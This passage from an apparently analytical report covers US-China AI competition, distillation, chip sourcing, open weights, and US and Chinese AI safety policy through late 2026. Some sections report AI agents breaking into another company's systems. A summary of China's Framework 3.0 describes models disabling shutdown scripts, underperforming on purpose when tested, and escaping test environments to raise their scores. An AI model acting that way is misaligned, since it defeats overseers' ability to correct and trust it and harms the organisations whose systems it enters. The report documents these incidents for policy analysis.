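| Z.ai | GLM-5 series | Open weights | Hopper (the older Nvidia generation) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open weights and some training tasks | Hopper |

The matches are too exact to be chance, but they identify only the chip that generated the starting numbers. A company could have set up a model on Blackwell chips and then trained it on others. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he hasn't named them, and no outside group has repeated all the hardware tests. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the traces also don't prove a breach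 of export law, since the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель* relays a stronger claim. Before V4's release, an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, probably located in Inner Mongolia, but did not explain how the US government knew. DePue's work supports the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips but cannot confirm their location. Huawei's statement may also be true, since V4's training had many stages. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend hardware, so domestic chips can already handle part of the training.

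The shift to Huawei is further along in serving users. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They write that Huawei supplies chips DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, and in return DeepSeek's engineers make those chips useful.

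### Distillation

A developer can distil a stronger model into a weaker one by training the weaker model on the stronger model's answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Companies routinely distil their own models without objection. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding. It then had a single model write answers and adjusted that model's probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. Outsiders can rarely do this with a closed American model, because they see the text of its answers but not the full set of probabilities behind that text.

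OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they have found large distillation campaigns, some of which used networks of accounts to hide who was asking. Anthropic published the most detailed accusation in February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges. Anthropic traced the accounts using network addresses and other data that outsiders cannot check. In April the White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale.

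DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI. This does not rule out that its web data contained ChatGPT answers posted by other people. When asked about the official's claims, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to drawing ideological lines and overusing export controls, but did not address distillation.

The distillation campaigns probably happened, since three competing companies describe similar ones, but it is much harder to establish how much they contributed to Chinese progress. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges yielded 10,000 tokens, they would total 1.5 billion, less than 0.005% of the text in V4-Pro's pre-training. But a small set of well-chosen answers can matter a lot in post-training, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected. Chan argues that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that American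 researchers recognise the published Chinese work as original. V4's efficiency on long texts supports his view, because a competitor cannot learn how to build a more efficient cache from a chatbot's answers. Distillation is more likely to explain how quickly Chinese models gain a skill, such as programming, after an American model has shown it.

### Why they publish weights

A company with little capacity to serve users gains from letting others run its model. DeepSeek charges twice as much at peak hours as off-peak to balance demand. In September it began sending all requests for V4-Pro to the smaller V4.1-Flash until a new Pro version is ready. It said the reason was V4.1-Flash's better performance, but the smaller model also needs less computing per request. Even so, 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reports a second brief outage within a week in early November and attributes it partly to a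 surge in use. With open weights, a cloud company or a university can run the model on its own chips, and DeepSeek still gains a user of its technology.

Open weights also spread a company's models faster than subscriptions would. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast and cheap. A Chinese company that many foreign customers distrust can more easily sell them a model they can run on their own machines than a service that sends their data to China.

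Recruitment is another motive for releasing models openly. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang described open source as more of a cultural choice than a commercial one. He said engineers take pride when others build on their work, and that this helps attract talent. DeepSeek can hardly match American salaries, but it can offer recognition at a lower cost.

The companies give up some revenue in return, and Moonshot has begun to limit the loss. Under its licence for K3.1 Pro, a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek still uses the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. This precaution matters more for open weights because the company cannot recall them after release.

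### Price pressure and the pace of others

At launch, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 (Qu, *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*). V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and $0.003 per million input tokens already in its cache (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The cache price matters most for software agents, which repeatedly reread the same files. A job in which an agent reads ten million tokens, 95% of them from the cache, and writes 100,000 would cost about $0.16 off-peak, compared with $1.56 without the cache discount.

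An estimate that Brand and Lambert cite puts DeepSeek's gross margin as high as 90% with its own software. If that is roughly right, the low prices reflect low costs, and competitors can't expect DeepSeek to run out of money. But the margin excludes research and training, and in April DeepSeek was looking for its first outside investment.

DeepSeek's V4 put pressure on Chinese rivals first, and shares in Z.ai and MiniMax each fell 9% on the day it came out. American companies have to cut prices on simpler work or offer something the free models can't do, which gives them a reason to release stronger models sooner. But nobody has shown that this pressure changed the date of an American release. Customers still pay a large premium for the best model, and according to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled in 2026.

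Published methods affect pace more directly because any laboratory can use them. Z.ai used DeepSeek's sparse attention, so it did not have to invent its own. American companies benefit too. Brand and Lambert write that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek models to train its Nemotron models. Open release speeds up weaker laboratories in both countries, but it probably helps Chinese ones more because they have less compute for finding such methods themselves.

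American officials and companies have begun to respond. In October the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. The American start-up Reflection released Beam, which Brand and Lambert consider the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though weaker than the best Chinese ones.

### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to put AI to use in manufacturing, health care, science, education and public services. The State Council's August 2025 plan set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for the capability of the best model. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

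DeepSeek describes itself as "focused on building world-leading general artificial intelligence", and Liang said in 2024 that AGI was its goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Chan acknowledges such statements but thinks that Chinese industry as a whole cares more about efficiency, adoption and robots.

Officials have also paid attention to AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would fit AI Plus equally well.

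Spending and chip policy are better evidence of Beijing's priorities than the terms it uses. Robots and other "embodied" AI are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. Local governments help run laboratories where people demonstrate tasks for robots to learn. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use domestic chips. Beijing has kept most of the available H200 chips out of the mainland. If it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the first country to build it would dominate, it would have let them in.

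The common claim is right about Beijing's current priorities, but it doesn't follow that Beijing would be content to stay behind. China would also need a domestic chip industry for a long contest over AGI, and the government has not stopped any laboratory from pursuing AGI. An American strategist who assumes that China has no interest in AGI could be badly wrong within a few years, even if that assumption explains Chinese policy well today.

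### Firms or the state

Private companies have set the pace of Chinese models so far. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with money from Liang's hedge fund, and its engineers developed the methods that save compute. The government announced AI Plus in March 2024 but published the detailed plan only after DeepSeek released both models. Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi compete with DeepSeek for users and investors. If DePue is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot also set up their best models on American chips while officials were urging companies to buy Chinese ones.

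The state's influence is strongest over hardware, where it has sometimes slowed the companies down. According to an August 2025 report in the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. The report relies on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons for the delay. But other Chinese laboratories released new models throughout that time, which fits the report's account.

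State support may speed up Chinese AI later. Chan reports that domestic chips made up about 41% of the Chinese AI chip market by 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Export controls also pushed buyers towards domestic chips, so the shift is not all due to state support. Chinese laboratories will depend far more on what Huawei can make and whom the state lets it supply, because foreign data centres are now mostly closed to them.

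Beijing could also gain some control over model releases. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad. The draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert think the alarm about the proposal was overblown. Some specialists see the proposal as a way to prevent sales of Chinese start-ups such as Manus to Western buyers. If the ministry later removed the automatic approval, a Chinese company would need official permission to publish its models' weights.

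## US federal policy from the 2023 executive order to the 2026 White House accord

Federal policy on AI safety changed direction in January 2025, when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. The leading AI companies stayed much the same, and both presidents saw China as the rival to beat. In his farewell address, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world on the development of AI". The handover is therefore a rough test of how much safety commitments depend on who is president.

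### Biden's order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report to the Commerce Department. The report had to cover the training run, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them from theft, and the model's results in tests for dangerous abilities. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

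About 25,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, would take nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. No company had announced a model trained with that much computation when Biden signed the order. Even DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from 2026, needed only about a tenth as much for its pre-training. The reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of American models and covered almost nothing else.

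It also required companies only to report information. A model did not have to pass any test, and no official gained the power to stop a release. Biden also directed NIST to write guidance on testing, and the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute there to evaluate models. Congress never turned any of this into law. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

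### Repeal, and the campaign against state laws

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so companies no longer had to tell the federal government about large training runs. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to undo any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. It also called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House called Biden's safeguards "onerous".

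Trump ended the compulsory part of Biden's policy but kept voluntary testing. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later measured how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all voluntarily agreed to let CAISI review their models.

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered, on 23 July. Three executive orders accompanied it, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). They sped up data-centre construction, promoted exports of American AI, and required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and "ideological neutrality" first.

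By then the administration's supporters in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump pursued the same goal through Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflicted with national policy, challenge them in court and withhold some funding from states that kept them. The order exempted laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own purchases.

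An executive order binds federal agencies, but only Congress or a court can override a state law. The White House therefore asked Congress in 2026 to pre-empt state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not pre-empted them by early December.

### What the states did

California had acted before Trump's December order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, but a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the federal order that Trump revoked. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and report serious incidents to the state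 within 15 days. They may not punish employees who report dangers.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Its requirements are similar to those of California's SB 53, except that a company has 72 hours to report an incident. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

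Because a company trains one model for the whole country, it can hardly write a safety framework for Californians alone. A few large states can therefore set something close to a national standard for frontier models, which is what the White House objects to. But some states have retreated. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI and discrimination with a narrower duty to tell people when a company uses AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Federal pressure may have contributed, though business groups had fought the original law from the start and already won a delay.

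### Executive Order 14409

The administration first moved back towards federal oversight in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. In May Trump cancelled the planned signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity, and on 2 June he signed a revised version. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement.

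Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can submit a model voluntarily. If it qualifies, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before the developer passes it to other trusted partners, and can use it during that time to look for weaknesses in federal networks and critical infrastructure. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

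The May draft had allowed up to 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The limit in the signed version was much closer to 14 days than to 90.

The same month, the Commerce Department began to require export licences for certain Anthropic models, though it allowed their release to named partners. The Trump administration otherwise preferred voluntary controls on frontier models, but its officials objected less to binding ones when they could treat the model as a sensitive export.

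### The Accord

In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Demands for regulation followed, but Axios reported in mid-September that Trump had rejected AI guardrails and declared that the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he invited the heads of the technology industry to the White House and produced the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

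Six executives signed the accord for their companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's decision not to sign matters less because the main frontier developers all did.

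The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
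- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The four layers do not set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

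Trump called the Accord "morally binding", meaning it has no legal force. It leaves room for a later law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

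| Measure | Whom it covers | What they must or may do | Who gets the results | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Report training runs, security and test results | Commerce Department | Binding until January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | The public and the state | Binding |
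| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers that volunteer a model | Give early access for up to 30 days | NSA and other agencies | Voluntary |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six signatories | Set up internal controls and outside audits | The company's own board | Voluntary |

On paper, the Accord goes further than Biden's order because it calls for an outside audit, which the order never required. But the results stay inside the company, so an official who wants to know whether a model failed its tests still has to ask the company.

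The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may still give the promises some force. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a company that advertises independent audits and doesn't carry them out could face a deception case. The FTC has used this reasoning against companies that broke their own privacy policies, but it is unclear whether it would do the same over an agreement the president celebrated.

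Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The appointment puts one official in charge but gives him no power over companies beyond what existing law provides.

### The midterm elections and Congress

Three days after the Accord, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, so more states may now pass their own AI laws.

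In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined two subjects, and the local ballots suggest voters were thinking of data centres. They approved dozens of measures to restrict them (about 33 by one count, more than 40 by another), mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Those votes don't necessarily reflect a view on testing frontier models.

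Several bills on frontier models were before Congress by then. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with bipartisan support, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be much stronger than any in Biden's order.

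Despite its support, the bill's future is now less certain. Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the bill. She would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would be much less attractive to companies that want one national rule, because states could still set stricter ones.

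Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency was ready to oversee it. Landes reports a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the pause and penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Ted Lieu's narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems.

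None of these had become law by early December, and any that fail to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then need at least four Republican votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they will need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House, even if no Democrat defects. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled it out, but some incoming chairs oppose it because it would take business from their own committees.

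Chip export restrictions may come first, because Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both support adding them to the year-end defence bill. A bipartisan majority is easier to assemble for limiting China than for limiting American developers. Democrats can also investigate without Trump's signature, and they plan to call witnesses and demand documents on how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

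### Why federal policy changed

Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order in January 2025 is good evidence that who is president affects federal AI policy, since a Democratic successor to Biden would almost certainly have kept the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, before any Chinese model had come close enough to alarm Washington. Trump signed it on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the model's success hit Nvidia's share price. No accident had discredited the order's reporting requirement either.

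The effect of company lobbying is harder to separate from that of Trump's own views, because the companies moved in the same direction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress in 2023 to license powerful models. By May 2025, in testimony that Abiri cites, he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In March 2025 OpenAI proposed a framework of "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and warned that state rules could undermine national security, while Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Trump's order of December 2025 and the voluntary measures of 2026 closely resemble these requests. But the companies made them after the repeal, so lobbying explains the later policy better than it explains the break with Biden.

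The industry was also divided over regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour it, while other technology companies and investors pledged up to $200 million to groups on the opposite side.

Incidents explain the turn back towards oversight in 2026 much better than the presidency does, since Trump was president both before and after the turn. Executive Order 14409 followed Mythos by about two months and addresses models' cyber abilities, which had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back. The Accord followed the summer's break-ins and includes a specific promise that models will not hack into systems. The match in content is stronger evidence than the timing, because a White House that only wanted to look responsible before an election could have chosen any safety topic. Trump's preferences still made both measures voluntary, and the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests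 that companies influenced the details.

Public opinion probably played some part in the Accord, which came five weeks before the midterms, though there is no direct evidence of this. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 shows that protecting AI companies from state regulation was unpopular among legislators of both parties well before the hacking incidents.

### What safety rules cost in speed

The official case against binding rules is that the United States would lose its lead over China. The Action Plan called it "a national security imperative" to keep American dominance "unquestioned and unchallenged". The strongest statement of this case is in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which says the United States leads because of the industry's talent and innovation "and because we refuse to stifle this innovation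 with overly burdensome regulation". Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should "outrace" China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

This argument depends on three premises: that a lead over China matters greatly to national security, that rules would slow American companies enough to shrink that lead, and that China would not slow down as well. If all three hold, even a sensible precaution could make the United States less safe.

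The timing is evidence against the claim that deregulation produced the American lead. American models already led while Biden's order was in force, and the acceleration that Epoch AI detected began six months after he signed it. The order's reporting requirement evidently did not prevent that acceleration. This is weak evidence about the effect of stricter rules, because writing a report takes a company almost no time or money.

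In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the stricter safety requirements, those in the California and New York bills. Companies would have to publish a safety policy, test for catastrophic abilities, protect whistleblowers and report problems to the government. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a company would spend $25 million on the same work and guesses that training a model such as GPT-6 will cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at the laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He adds another 1% for the next round of requirements, such as outside audits. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American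 advantage in compute to 9.8-fold.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every equal multiplication of compute buys the same amount of time, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction c reduces the lead by

T × log₁₀(1 + c), where T is 12 to 24 months.

| Rise in training costs | Reduction in the lead |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% | 15 to 30 days |
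| 100% | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

IFP estimates that sixteen times the compute gives a 13-month lead, which implies a T of about 11 months and slightly smaller losses. With either value of T, the loss would still be under a month even if Alexander's estimate were too low by a factor of five. Rules would threaten a lead of six to eight months only if they nearly doubled the cost of training.

His figures are mostly guesses, and they account for money better than for delays. A company with billions of dollars can easily pay for an audit, but it can't recover a month in which a regulator holds its model. If the 30-day window in Trump's order were compulsory, it would use up about an eighth to a sixth of the American lead, measured by public release. The 90 days in the May draft would use up between three eighths and a half. Either delay would be more serious than a 1% cost.

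Even so, the loss would happen only once, because releasing every model 30 days later shifts the whole series by 30 days and doesn't add a further delay with each model. The company's researchers can meanwhile use the finished model to build its successor. Chinese companies would also have to wait another 30 days to distil it, so part of the delay would fall on them.

Alexander also finds the official position inconsistent. He points out that Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race with China while working to loosen chip export controls, which matter far more to that race. He cites IFP projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports. By the same formula, going from tenfold to twofold would shorten the US lead by 8 to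 17 months. Most of that loss has not happened, because Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Trump approved. Still, the administration considered every month of lead decisive, yet it accepted a risk to that lead from chip exports that it would not accept from audits.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the first premise as well as the second. He thinks a lead gained by dropping safeguards is worth little because it would last only months, while the safeguards would be gone for good. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His article's title plays on mutually assured destruction, since both countries would end up exposed to the same accidents and misuse.

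The percentages only weakly support this, because they have collapsed while the Chinese lag in months has not. American companies lose each advantage quickly but keep gaining new ones, so their lead persists. Abiri is still right that dropping a safeguard in 2025 gave no permanent advantage over the Chinese models of 2026.

A temporary lead might still be decisive if a model could disable an opponent's defences or speed up AI research so much that nobody could catch up. The White House would then have good reason to avoid even a week's delay. But people who expect such a model usually also believe that building it in a hurry would be extremely dangerous, which strengthens the case for testing it. Their view therefore supports safeguards that cause little delay at least as much as it supports speed.

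Abiri also argues that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, which studies generally find has small effects on competitiveness. But carmakers had years to adapt to emission standards, while the leading AI model changes every few months, so the research better supports the claim that AI rules would do modest harm than the claim that they would help. Alexander's more relevant example is SB 53, which makes developers disclose how they secure unreleased models. A company that guards its models better also loses fewer secrets to Chinese spies.

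The evidence supports Alexander's estimate for the laws that states have passed. Disclosure, testing and incident reports shorten a lead measured in months by days or weeks, and export policy can change that lead much more. His estimate does not cover the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop American development above 10²⁵ operations until an agency was set up, regardless of what China did. A pause like that could eliminate the whole lead. It would not bind Chinese laboratories, and DeepSeek reached V4-Pro's level with a pre-training run just under the limit.

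## Chinese safety rules and company commitments

China has more binding rules on AI than the US federal government, but most of them control what AI services may show the public. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for two aims. One is content control, which keeps politically sensitive or socially disruptive material out of a model's answers. The other is preventing severe harm, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid or escaping its operators' control. A model can pass every content check and still be very good at hacking, so the number of Chinese rules is a poor guide to how well China protects against severe harm.

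### What the binding rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022. The deepfake rules require companies to label synthetic content conspicuously, and since September 2025 companies must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that when the 2021 and 2022 rules were introduced, officials already saw risks in powerful future systems, but their immediate priority was content.

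The 2023 measures on generative AI reflected the same priority. They require a company to assess the security of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and to register it, before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 standard for this assessment, the company compiles at least 2,000 test questions on 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and copyright infringement. Testers check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

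The measures don't apply to models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it. Biden's 2023 order had covered models at that stage, before public release.

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added the law's first mention of AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it creates no new legal requirements. Concordia AI is a research group in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety and advises Chinese developers.

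Rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. They ban AI partners for minors, though Concordia AI believes regulators still encourage companion services in principle (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. Binding rules can change what Chinese companies offer, but these protect users from emotional harm and do not address hacking or weapons.

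The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to addressing severe harm. The CAC issued them with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, and they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A longer version in The Standard adds that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, expects to be the world's first.

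China's current rules don't require AI models to be tested for dangerous abilities before release. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* shows that responsibility for AI safety is spread over at least eight bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), four other civilian ministries or commissions, the security services and the army. This slows agreement on a single law.

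### From warnings to standards

Since 2023 the CAC has preferred technical standards to new binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards. TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024.

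The first version already included loss of control. It said it could not be ruled out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for power. Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, where people use it and how widely (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

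*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern in Framework 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect it to foreshadow technical standards and possibly regulation. China Daily reports that a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote, in a commentary on the CAC's website, that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Because these three aims are grouped together, officials can work on severe harm without starting a separate policy.

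TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. It wrote the document with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about severe harm than the earlier versions. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did in July. TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, possibly faster than people can predict or control, and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risk.

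Yet TC260's framework lists these dangers alongside illegal content, biased training data and foreign export controls, which it counts as a supply-chain risk. It does not tell Chinese companies to put severe harms first, and it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

### The commitments of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the commitments, and the ministry's research institute, CAICT, announced them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. Singer finds some identical wording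 and thinks the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one.

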